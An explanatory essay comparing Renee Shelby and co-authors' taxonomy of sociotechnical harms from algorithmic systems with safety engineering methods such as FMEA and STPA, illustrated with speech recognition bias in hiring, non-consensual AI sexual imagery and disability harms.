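# Renee Shelby's sociotechnical account of harm compared with AI safety approaches

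## What Shelby and her co-authors mean by sociotechnical harm

Renee Shelby is a sociologist of technology at Google, and much of her research is about how people use technology to abuse others. Her doctoral dissertation was on sexual violence, technology and activism (Georgia Tech, *Congratulations to Dr. Renee Shelby*, 2020), and her recent papers include surveys of AI-generated sexual images in three countries (Google Research, *Renee Shelby*).

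Shelby's account of harm comes from *Sociotechnical Harms*, a paper with eleven authors, nine of them with posts at Google. In it, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022; final version 2023) set out to sort the harms that arise from algorithmic systems, meaning software that ranks, classifies, predicts or generates things. They define sociotechnical harms as "the adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the ...", and say these experiences arise through an "interplay of technical system components and societal power dynamics".

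The term "adverse" in the definition has no threshold of severity, and the paper's examples range from irritation with a voice assistant to wrongful arrest.

"Lived experience" locates harm in people's lives rather than in the system itself. On this definition, a wrong output that nobody sees or acts on is an error but harms no one. The phrase also affects what counts as evidence, and many of the paper's examples are quotations from people who told researchers what had happened to them.

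"Deployment and operation" means that harm begins when people use a system or when others use it on them. Read strictly, this definition is narrower than the paper's own list of harms, which includes the energy used to train models and working conditions in AI supply chains. Both can cause harm before anyone deploys a system.

The most important word is "interplay". The authors call this interplay "co-productive", a term from science and technology studies for the way technology and social order shape each other. Designers decide what data to collect, which categories to use and what sort of user to imagine, and those decisions tend to follow the norms of their society. The finished system then affects people whose social standing already differs by race, gender, disability or class. The authors use the term social power for these differences and for what they let some groups do or keep from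 others.

Sociotechnical harm contrasts with model behaviour, which is what an AI model outputs or does, considered apart from who uses it and where. Shelby and her co-authors aim for harm reduction, which means making harms less likely or less severe by changing the technology, the way people use it or the social setting.

### How the authors built their taxonomy

The paper is a scoping review, a literature survey that maps what a field has covered without pooling results into a single estimate. Between February and July 2022, the authors searched a large database of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "allocative harm" and found 85 papers after removing duplicates. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the output of non-governmental and professional organisations. They excluded 38 sources that were irrelevant or whose full text they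 could not get, leaving 172.

Two researchers read each text separately and noted how it defined or framed harm. The group then sorted these notes using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers cluster passages under themes and treat their own judgement as part of the method. For example, they combined "physical harm" and "physical injury" into one code. They did the clustering three times and asked product managers, engineers, user-experience researchers and ethicists to try the draft taxonomy on real or imagined projects.

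Five categories came out of this.

| Category | What it covers | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Inputs or outputs that reproduce beliefs ranking some social groups below others | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | Systems that withhold information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups | Advertisers target housing advertisements by race, so some people see fewer homes to rent or buy |
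| Quality-of-service | Systems that work less well for people of certain identities | Speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Uses of technology that damage relations between people, or a person's sense of control over their own life | After a break-up, a man uses the app for his former girlfriend's car to interfere with it |
| Social system | Damage to institutions, shared knowledge, culture, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda and create a false impression of mass agreement |

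Researchers had largely agreed on definitions for the first three categories before the review began, and each contains between 10 and 14 codes. Shelby and her co-authors assembled the other two themselves, from 66 codes for interpersonal harm and 68 for social-system harm, so these two are looser. The phrase "lived experience" also fits social-system harm less well, because people often feel it only indirectly and may not be able to trace it to any one incident.

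A review of this sort supports claims about how researchers describe harm, but it has no figures for how often any harm occurs. Shelby and her co-authors took the idea that harm is sociotechnical from earlier scholarship rather than from counting papers, and it needs support from argument and from cases.

### Why the model alone is not enough

As reconstructed here, Shelby and her co-authors' argument starts with the person harmed. Everyone a system affects has a social position, which includes their income, way of speaking, medical history, and power to contest a decision. How an output affects them depends partly on that position. One person the paper quotes kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and could not find a way to tell the app to stop. Someone still pregnant might have found the same advertisements mildly useful. The system had not malfunctioned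 in any ordinary sense, because the person quoted had been pregnant.

The harm an error causes depends on the setting as well as the person. When a voice assistant gets a word wrong, the user usually only has to repeat it, but in a clinic the wrong word may be the name of a drug. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of the technology's use for medical notes, cites an evaluation that found a word error rate of about 7.4 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for professional transcription. Many of the errors were clinically significant, including wrong measurements and drug names.

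If the same behaviour harms different people differently, and its harms also vary from place to place, then somebody who examines only the behaviour cannot tell what harm will follow. This inference is sound, but it still leaves a use for tests of model behaviour, provided that someone reads the results alongside facts about use. A tester can build the setting into a good test, for example by playing the recogniser real clinical dictation and counting the wrong drug names. But to design that test, the tester has to know what doctors dictate and which mistakes hurt patients, and according to the argument, a model cannot supply that knowledge by itself.

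Shelby and her co-authors apply the same reasoning to earlier taxonomies. Some of these sort harms by type of model, with one list for language models, for example, and another for image-captioning systems. Shelby and her colleagues call this approach highly useful to people who work on a single model, because it directs them to the harms that the model's computations can produce. It is less useful to a team building a search engine or a social media feed, where several kinds of model run at once and much depends on how people use the product.

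Other taxonomies sort by type of failure. One that Shelby and her co-authors discuss lists four kinds of problematic behaviour: discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Such lists help an auditor find a technology's failure modes, the ways in which a part or a step can go wrong, but the authors object that the lists often give little help in anticipating who or what the failure will harm. A search for malfunctions could also miss the car app, which may be working exactly as its designers intended when it lets a second person control the air conditioning.

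### From transcription errors to a lost job

Speech recognition shows how a measurable fault in a model turns into harm. Engineers usually judge these systems by word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a human one, count the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

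Shelby and colleagues cite figures from a 2020 study in which researchers tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of recorded interviews. On average, the systems made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when the two groups spoke identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the way the systems processed sound.

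Those systems are now several generations old. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models that anyone can download, using recordings of speakers reading from the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate on every model, although on one the difference from white speakers fell within the margin of error. The most accurate model overall had an error rate of 8.5 per cent for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent for white speakers. These rates are far lower than those of 2020, but comparing them does not measure progress, because reading a prompt aloud is a different task from talking freely in an interview. The newer results do show that a large relative gap can persist in accurate systems.

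Ginjala and colleagues found that the model with the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups was also the least accurate, with an error rate of 41.6 per cent for Black speakers. The relative gap was small because error rates were high for every group. They recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the ratio between groups. Which matters more seems to depend on the use. Someone dictating a text message has to correct every wrong word, and it doesn't help that other people have as many to correct. An applicant whose transcript will be compared with other applicants' has more reason to care about the ratio.

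Shelby and colleagues classify the effort of changing how one speaks to get results from voice technology as increased labour, a form of quality-of-service harm. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight reported changing the way they spoke to get results, and 23 felt frustrated when errors occurred. One participant said that what usually worked was to talk "real clear" and leave out slang. The study is better evidence of what the harm is like than of how common it is, because Mengesha and colleagues recruited only people who already believed that errors came from the way they spoke, and they had no comparison group.

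Even so, the diaries expose a weakness in using error rate as a metric. When a speaker drops their dialect and the machine then transcribes them correctly, the error rate falls. An engineer who looked only at these transcripts would see an improvement, even though the speaker is still doing the extra work. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) adds that a system may not support Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole at all, in which case there is no transcript in which to count errors.

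In a job application, the harm can go well beyond extra effort. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies use AI to transcribe interview answers and to score candidates on clarity, keywords or sentiment. If the speech recogniser drops or garbles words that count towards the score, the candidate's score falls, and they may never speak to a human interviewer. The quality-of-service harm has then led to an allocative one, as Shelby and colleagues warn can happen with job application videos.

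The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes a similar case. It concerns D.K., an Indigenous Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent and who had worked for the software company Intuit for several years with positive feedback. Intuit turned her down for promotion after an automated video interview on a platform from the vendor HireVue, which the complaint describes as unlikely to recognise her speech accurately. She also alleged that some of the spoken questions and instructions had no subtitles, as Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reported. These allegations come from one side, but if they are true, the missing subtitles put her at a disadvantage that no test of the speech recogniser's accuracy could have revealed, because the fault was in the product around it.

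### Harms tied to a type of model

Shelby and her co-authors provide the best evidence against a sweeping version of their own argument. They accept that researchers have found certain harms to be inherent in particular kinds of model, and give the link between recommender systems and allocative harm as an example. They also expect that a system trained on text from an unequal society will probably contain some sort of representational harm unless someone intervenes. A tester who finds stereotypes throughout a model's output therefore knows something about the harm to come without studying its users.

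How much the tester knows depends on the category of harm. A tester can often recognize representational harm from the output, because a demeaning sentence is demeaning in many settings. Whether the car app causes harm, however, depends almost entirely on who has the password.

Hiring falls somewhere between. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people picked job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which the researchers had made racially biased. Participants who got no recommendations showed little bias, while those who got them tended to reproduce the system's bias. In a separate University of Washington test, three large language models (text-generating systems like those behind ChatGPT) ranked résumés with white-associated names higher 85 per cent of the time, and never ranked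 Black male names above white male ones.

Together, the two results favour the concession. Examining the models alone would have identified which applicants stood to lose, but the experimenters had to test human participants to learn that they mostly passed the bias on. Had the participants ignored the recommendations, the same model behaviour would have harmed the applicants much less.

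## What the definition implies for reducing harm

An employer who wanted to reduce the harm in the hiring experiment could have corrected the system's recommendations or changed how people used them. Shelby and colleagues hold that reducing sociotechnical harms generally takes social and cultural change as well as technical fixes. They write that technical fixes alone cannot remedy these harms because part of the cause is social.

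Shelby and her co-authors do not reject technical fixes. In their example of the car app, the woman had to call customer support to learn that a second person was connected. An app that showed her every connected user would have spared her the call. It would be much less help to someone whose partner insists on having the password.

People can also reduce a harm without changing any code. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) adopt the same definition of harm in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* and collect 96 cases in which people with no control over a system responded to harm it caused them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, switched off their apps together to feign a shortage of drivers, and fares rose. After protests, the authorities withdrew British A-level (school-leaving) grades that an algorithm had set and used teachers' grades instead. DeVrio and colleagues did not measure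 how often such responses work, and they note that ride-hailing companies still use algorithms to pay drivers unequally.

Shelby and colleagues recommend that product teams anticipate harms with a concrete use in mind, so they can ask who will be affected and what the product will let people do. They want teams to keep asking this throughout the product's life, so that they rely less on reacting after harm occurs. This is hard with a new kind of system, because there may be no users, no prototype and little research to consult. The taxonomy is meant to give teams a starting point.

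They also want affected communities to have more say in what counts as harm. These communities can identify problems that standard metrics miss. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) cites research in which punctuation errors in captions hindered deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers more than spelling mistakes did. Engineers would not learn this from word error rate scores. Wang and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses the language of participation while only extracting what it needs. Participation can range from one design session to letting people decide what a system is for.

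The last recommendation is a shared vocabulary. Someone drafting company policy may need only the term "representational harm", while an engineer building a test needs to know which group the system demeans and how. Umbach, Henry and Shelby say in *AI-Generated Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that effective action against sexual images made without consent requires machine-learning researchers, engineers, policy teams and scholars to work together.

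Shelby and colleagues offer no normative guidance on identifying, evaluating or controlling harms, because practitioners work in different circumstances and already have their own methods. They present the taxonomy as a supplement to those methods and say it would be a mistake to use it only to add up how much harm a system might do.

### Artists who wanted fewer safeguards

Shelby has since put the advice about communities into practice. For *Generative AI in Creative Practice* (2024), Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh brought together 15 artists from 10 countries who used text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They began recruiting in October 2022 through Google Arts and Culture, a non-commercial institute that works with artists and cultural organisations, and through participants' own contacts. The artists met online for two days of introductory talks and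 three workshops, which covered their creative process, who or what the models could harm, and how to reduce that harm.

The researchers looked for folk theories, the beliefs people form from experience to explain an algorithmic system and its effects. Two of the three theories about harm cast the models as the victims. According to these theories, engineers harmed the models by removing glitches, and product teams harmed them by adding safety filters and other limits. One British artist made videos from a model's blurry, smudged output and thought this output was truer to physical experience than crisp film. An Indian artist feared that limits would turn the models into "stencils as opposed to pencils". Several artists used a model's stereotypes as material for social criticism, which a filter could prevent.

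A model has no lived experience, so under the 2023 definition nothing can harm it. Under that definition, the complaint makes sense only if it is about harm to artists, who lose part of their medium. The third theory is much closer to Shelby's account because in it, harm also depends on context. For example, a stereotyped picture might expose prejudice when it hangs in a gallery but spread it when it illustrates a news story.

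All of the artists still wanted developers to get artists' meaningful consent before training models on their images. One recalled somebody training a model on pictures of a fellow artist and producing realistic images of him doing things he had never done. The artists accepted that models for a general audience need safeguards. They wanted more openness about how developers build the models and more control over the settings for themselves, and one wanted to be able to switch every safeguard off. They thought artists, developers and moderators should share responsibility.

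All 15 artists in the workshop already used the tools, and the researchers acknowledge that they probably view them more favourably than other artists do. An illustrator who had lost commissions to image models might have described very different harms. The workshop still gives developers good reason to consult artists, since a developer who consulted only engineers would probably have considered the removal of any glitch an improvement.

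### Sexual images made without consent

The artist who wants to switch off every safeguard and a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body both have a claim to say what counts as harm, but the woman may want much stricter safeguards. Shelby has also worked on the harm such images cause.

*'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), which Google Research lists among Shelby's publications, reports a survey of 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented to them. Respondents, who judged short invented scenarios, strongly condemned the practice, although few were familiar with the technology. They found images of an intimate partner less acceptable than images of a celebrity, and images intended for distribution less acceptable than images kept for personal use.

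The private images are an awkward case for the definition of harm because, if the maker shows the images to nobody and the person depicted never finds out, she has no adverse experience. Respondents judged these images less harshly, but anyone who thinks making them is wrong in itself has to appeal to consent rather than experience.

Henry and colleagues propose three responses in addition to technical fixes and punishment. These are ethical data governance, education in what they call digital sexual literacy, and restorative justice, in which the person responsible answers to the person harmed and tries to make amends. The survey found low familiarity with the technology, which is a reason to try education. It gives weaker support for restorative justice, because it measured attitudes and did not test whether any of these proposals reduces abuse.

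A companion paper by Shelby and four others gives a more direct reason to look beyond the image generator. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the paper's results from 7,231 people in the same three countries. About 3.2 per cent said they had made, shared or threatened to share such images, and 18 per cent had deliberately viewed AI-generated sexual images. Those who made them most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, while those who shared them most often called it fun or a joke. A filter might well stop some of the people who are experimenting, but it cannot change the attitude that sharing the images is funny. These figures are self-reported, so they may understate the abuse.

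The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes non-consensual intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls, but people in the survey who admitted sharing such images reported sharing images of men (56 per cent) more often than images of women (41 per cent). Both could be true, since the survey figures come from the small group willing to admit to sharing.

Google has an interest in this research. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* describes a project with the same aims and several of the same researchers. Google funded that project, and its Trust & Safety Research team helped carry it out.

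### How well the categories fit disability

The review by Wang and colleagues tests whether the taxonomy covers harms that Shelby and colleagues did not specifically set out to study. Wang and colleagues screened 423 publications, nearly all from 2019 to 2023, and kept 76. They identified 175 instances of harm to disabled people in these publications, labelled them with the taxonomy's sub-categories, and grouped them into 48 patterns. One instance came from a wheelchair user whose computer's face login recognised their cat but not them.

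Wang and colleagues found examples of every sub-category except environmental harm. That gap may be due more to their search than to the taxonomy, because they favoured research on people's direct experience with technology. They warn against using their counts to judge how common each harm is, partly for the same reason.

The good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues started from the categories and looked for examples, and because the two reviews share some sources. Both quote the same person, who was frustrated that apps got parts of their identity wrong and recognised only two genders. Shelby and colleagues filed the remark under denying people the opportunity to self-identify, while Wang and colleagues filed it under erasing social groups. A company that counted harms by category could therefore get different totals depending on who sorted them.

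The harms that did not fit are more informative. Wang and colleagues merged increased labour with loss of service, because for disabled users the two often differ only in severity. They also added three patterns:

- A user cannot check what the system produces, as when a blind person relies on an automatic description of a photograph.
- An institution adopts cheap assistive technology in place of better support, for instance by replacing sign-language interpreters with poor automatic translation.
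- A system treats disability as a defect in the person that needs curing, a view known as the medical model.

Each of the three fell under one of the five main categories, though the review lists the first under quality-of-service harm in one place and interpersonal harm in another. The broad categories therefore worked better than the finer ones.

### Objections to the taxonomy as a practical tool

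Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, compares reducing harms one at a time to whac-a-mole, in which each harm goes away for a while and then returns. He is criticising a general habit in technology and does not mention Shelby's paper. One of his examples is software that monitors students for cheating during online exams. A task force at the University of Southern California confirmed that the software made more errors with darker-skinned students. If the vendor corrected that, the software would still depend on every student having a quiet room, and the university would still have large classes and too few staff to supervise them. The software might still flag a student quoted in the disability review, whose eye condition causes uncontrolled eye movements.

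Shelby and colleagues largely share this diagnosis. They call for social change and encourage teams to study how one harm contributes to another. But they wrote the taxonomy mainly for practitioners, and no product team can change how a university staffs its courses. Johnson's criticism is a good reason not to leave harm reduction to companies, but correcting the error rate is still worthwhile because it would spare some students a false accusation now.

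In MINT Lab's *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Ned Cooper, Glen Berman and two co-authors make a more technical criticism. They argue that evaluating a system's effects on society requires a model of how harm emerges from the system, the people using it and the structures around them. Taxonomies of impact rarely state such a model, they say, so evaluations that use them are inherently limited. They propose starting from governance instead.

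Shelby and her co-authors can answer that their definition already names the interplay of technology and power as the source of harm, and that their categories outline some of the ways that harm arises. For example, they trace quality-of-service harms to developers who optimise a model for the users they imagine. This answers part of the criticism, because a team can use the categories to decide where to look. But the team also needs evidence about its own product and users to estimate how much harm would remain if it loosened a filter or retrained a model, which is also why Shelby and her co-authors advise working from a concrete use.

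Shelby and colleagues raise two further problems with their taxonomy. First, a list of harms means a team doesn't have to rely on what its members happen to think of, but it can also draw attention away from harms that aren't on it. Second, their sources are mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and leave out much of the work of community advocates. They therefore ask readers to keep imagining new harms and to treat the taxonomy as unfinished.

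The disability review supports both the worry and the response, since a new group of researchers found three missing patterns and added them. It does little to close the language gap, because Wang and colleagues also searched mainly computing research with English keywords. The artist workshop did a little more to close it, although it too was in English. A Kenyan participant who had looked through a large public set of training images noticed problems with its labels for Maasai people, which a reviewer without knowledge of the Maasai could easily have missed.

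The hardest problem for a company is deciding which harms to reduce first. The definition has no threshold of severity, and Shelby and her co-authors say the order of their categories implies no ranking. This is reasonable, because any ranking depends on values and circumstances that a literature review cannot settle. Cooper, Berman and their co-authors go further and call impacts on society incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them all. Shelby and her colleagues asked participants in the artist workshop which harms were most important to reduce and why, but the theories they drew from the answers concern openness, control and responsibility rather than an order of harms.

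A company that makes an image generator still has to decide how strict its filter should be. Most people would probably put the woman in the fake nude ahead of the artist who loses a glitch, because her injury is worse and she never chose to use the product. Those are good reasons, but they are not part of the taxonomy. A company that relied on the taxonomy alone could fix whichever harms were cheapest to fix and still call its work harm reduction.

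## How the account compares with safety engineering

Since the 1940s, engineers have had procedures for deciding which dangers to tackle first. Safety engineering, which developed in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, is the discipline of finding and controlling dangerous conditions before they cause accidents. Shelby co-wrote three studies that apply it to AI. Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University, who also worked part-time at Google Research, led all three.

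### Failure, hazard and harm

Engineers distinguish a failure from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm even if no part has failed. Harm, in the 2023 definition, is an adverse lived experience. In an automated job interview, the speech recogniser might drop half an answer, which is a failure. The employer might then rank applicants on unchecked transcripts, which is a hazard, and an applicant who misses out on the job as a result is harmed.

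The hazard can arise even when no part of the system fails. Suppose the recogniser is as accurate as its maker promised, the scoring software counts keywords correctly, and the recruiter follows company policy by reading only the top 20 applications. A deaf applicant is still eliminated if their answers happen to be among those the recogniser gets wrong within its permitted error rate.

People who write about AI often confuse risks with harms. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) points to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe hurts nobody until something else happens, so a team that classifies it as a harm may never ask who would get hurt.

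### Scoring failures with FMEA

Engineers have used Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. The analyst divides a system into its functions, or a process into its steps, and lists the ways each could go wrong. For every failure mode the analyst records the effect, the cause and the control, meaning the check that ought to catch it. Each of these gets a score from 1 to 10: severity (S) for the effect, occurrence (O) for the cause and detection (D) for the control. The product is the risk priority number:

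RPN = S × O × D

The team then works out remedies, starting with the highest numbers.

A high detection score has to mean that a failure is hard to detect, or the failures everyone would notice would rank highest. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) follows the car industry's standard, which gives 10 to the failures least likely to be caught. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) prints the scale in reverse, so it is not a reliable source for the scale.

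An FMEA of the interview software might include these rows. All the scores are fictitious.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser garbles an answer (all applicants) | 8 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| Recogniser garbles an answer (deaf applicants) | 8 | 9 | 8 | 576 |
| Spoken question has no subtitles | 7 | 3 | 3 | 63 |
| Upload stalls and the applicant has to record again | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

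The first two rows describe the same fault in the same recogniser. Deaf applicants are a small share of all applicants, so an analyst who scores occurrence across everyone gives the fault a 2, which makes it look much less urgent than it is for the people it affects. The standard form doesn't require the analyst to split the row. Shelby's account has the most to add to FMEA here, because a team that already expects quality-of-service harm will know to score the groups separately.

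Multiplying the scores also involves a value judgement. A failure that makes somebody lose their job but is rare and easy to catch might score 9 × 2 × 1 = 18, half the score of the stalled upload. A company may accept that ranking, but it should know that the ranking comes from the formula.

### Tracing control with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method, which engineers have used in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme. It has no scores. The analyst looks for hazards in the way people and machines direct one another, in four steps:

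1. *Define the losses.* The analyst lists the people with a stake in the system and what each could lose. An applicant could lose a job she is qualified for, and the employer could lose a good candidate. The analyst then names hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the employer ranking people on transcripts that misstate their answers.
2. *Model who controls what.* Each controller sends control actions to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. The vendor configures the recogniser, the employer sets the pass mark and arranges help for disabled applicants, and the recruiter decides who goes through. All the recruiter gets back is a score.
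3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each action, the analyst considers what happens if the controller fails to take it, takes it wrongly or takes it at the wrong time. The recruiter might reject someone because of a garbled transcript. The employer might arrange a human captioner a week after the interview.
4. *Trace how each could come about.* The recruiter rejects the applicant because the only person who knows what she said, the applicant herself, never sees the transcript.

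The last step leads to a requirement that applicants be able to read and correct the transcript before the software scores it. An employer could meet this requirement without improving the recogniser. An FMEA of the recogniser alone would probably have missed it, because the fault is in the information passed between the parts. However, STPA does not estimate likelihoods, so a company with 40 unsafe control actions still has to decide for itself where to start.

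### What practitioners thought of the two methods

For the earliest of the three studies, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and only two were engineers by job title. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. About ten minutes of discussion followed.

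One product manager said that sociologists "come from the harm perspective", while engineers often think about failure. Whichever method they use, colleagues who mean different things by the same word take longer to agree on what the risks are.

The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work some needed structure. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few already did something similar. They had doubts about applying it to a large model. One research scientist said such a model's functions are spread through the whole network, with no boundaries to divide it along. Another called the method "very agnostic to the socio-technical context at first glance". Several wanted it to specify who is affected, and asked how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society.

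Scoring social harms is also a problem. Speaking about risk assessment in general, a researcher said that nobody can tell whether some social harms are 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely. Giving such a harm an occurrence score of 5 would make an unknown probability look like a moderate one.

Participants liked that STPA starts from people and what they stand to lose. An ethicist warned, however, that analysts would be "choosing proxies for social phenomena" and that the proxies would be inadequate. Others could not see where to draw the diagram's boundary for harms such as ecological harm. The most common objection to both methods was about the companies. One product manager said the methods were so far from the existing engineering culture that a firm would need to hire an entirely new type of person.

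The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and only fifteen minutes to judge a method that engineers spend years learning. Their reactions are decent evidence about what would stop a technology company from adopting FMEA or STPA, but they provide almost no evidence about how well either method works. Rismani and colleagues say that either method might make software that classifies people by gender marginally safer, but that neither could address the objection to automating the task at all.

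### Trying both methods on an image generator

The 2023 case study provides some of the missing evidence. Rismani, Shelby and four co-authors applied both methods without changes to a text-to-image product at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters that screen prompts and images, and a film-maker's use of the finished tool for a client. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had built, evaluated or released such models. Rismani led the analysis and spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

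Rismani and colleagues found more than 50 failures and hazards without knowing how the image model worked inside. At the data stage they listed 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use, and the finished model might then draw nothing in response to them. New words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups would find the tool less useful. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

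STPA found the same filter problem and others that the FMEA had missed, including two that testing the image model alone would not reveal. The team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. In the modelled arrangement, the product team also never saw the filter's results on finished images, so it could not learn from them.

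Rismani and colleagues rightly stress that they uncovered social risks with methods not designed for the purpose, but they took their list of losses from what artists and developers said they valued, and that list already included loss of diversity and loss of accessibility. The artists had discussed harm after a presentation of Shelby's taxonomy. An analyst who began with the losses traditional in engineering (death, injury, damaged property) could have followed every step correctly and never reached the word filter. The case study is therefore good evidence that the two approaches work together, but weaker evidence that safety engineering finds social harm on its own.

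The study also does not show how much the methods added. It had no comparison group of people who simply brainstormed for the same number of hours, and none of its authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Since the hazards are predictions, it is also hard to say how many were real.

### Measures that stop short of harm

A company that has found a hazard will usually want to measure it. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reviewed the measures that computing researchers had proposed for ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. They searched for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, added more from citations and expert advice, and found 791 measures in 257 papers. Google funded the research.

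They connect each measure to harm through a chain of component, attribute, measure, hazard and harm. A component is part of the system, such as its training data, model or output. An attribute is something observable about the component, and a measure quantifies it. If the attribute leaves its safe range, the system is in a hazardous state, which may lead to harm as Shelby and colleagues define it. In the interview software, the component is the transcript and the attribute is its accuracy for different groups of speakers. The measure is the gap in word error rate between those groups, the hazard is that the software works less well for some of them, and the harm is what happens to the applicant.

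Most researchers measure near the beginning of this chain. Of the 791 measures, some of which assess more than one component, 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output, and 25.4 per cent the interaction between users and output. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of a component to harm that users experienced.

Only 26.9 per cent of the measures had a stated criterion for what result would be bad, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. One rule of thumb is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most advantaged group's. Suppose an employer advances 50 per cent of hearing applicants and 41 per cent of deaf ones. The ratio is 82 per cent, so the employer passes, but passing does not help the deaf applicants whose speech the recogniser transcribed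 wrongly.

The gaps are widest for some of the harms described earlier. The review found no measure for technology-facilitated violence, which includes the misuse of the car app. The measures of social-system harm covered only the environment and people's access to information, including whether they can understand a system. None addressed damage to culture, politics or the economy.

These figures depend partly on how Rismani and colleagues decided which hazard and harm each measure pointed to, and another team might have sorted many of them differently. Their search also ended before companies began most of the evaluations they now run on general-purpose models. Some of the missing evidence may exist in research the review did not cover, since a paper that proposes a new fairness metric is unlikely to include a study of what later happened to rejected applicants. The University of Washington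 hiring experiment, for instance, traced the effects of biased recommendations as far as people's choices. Even so, someone choosing a measure from this literature would largely have to assume that it is linked to harm.

### Which losses count

Shelby argues against judging a model in isolation, and most safety engineers who study whole systems would agree. They call safety an emergent property because it comes from how a system's parts interact, not from any single part. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which examines how readily analysts can apply STPA to AI, includes people, processes and the environment in the system. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* describes sociotechnical thinking as long established in safety engineering.

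Safety engineers disagree about which losses to analyse. Traditionally, they have tried to prevent physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft by ten researchers at the University of York, proposes adding psychological harm, which it defines broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration. One of its examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

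Fearnley and colleagues would exclude systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities and social structures, from AI safety. They cite Shelby's taxonomy as an influential list of the ways AI contributes to such harm. They argue that safety assessment depends on identifying a risk and estimating its likelihood and severity, which is extremely difficult when the harm is indirect, takes years to appear and depends on politics and economics. They also worry that "safety" would come to mean avoiding anything undesirable, and quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this to putting America's workplace safety regulator in charge of preventing discrimination and retraining laid-off workers.

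The practical reason holds for the most diffuse harms in the taxonomy, such as the erosion of trust in elections, because no analyst can give them a sensible occurrence score. But much of what Shelby and colleagues list happens to identifiable people in a short time, and for these harms the proposed boundary produces odd results. Safety engineers would have to consider frustration with a voice assistant, although it would usually be an acceptable risk. They would count a lost promotion only for the distress it caused, because Fearnley and colleagues assign economic and social harms to "ethical AI", a wider category that contains safe AI. Yet the lost promotion is easier to observe than the distress, and an analyst can trace it through the interview software step by step.

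A better test for which harms safety engineers should take on would be whether somebody can trace the path from the system to the loss. The promotion and the car app would pass, and most damage to democracy would fail, at least for now. The test would also address much of the worry about overload, since engineers would decline any harm their methods cannot handle, whatever its type.

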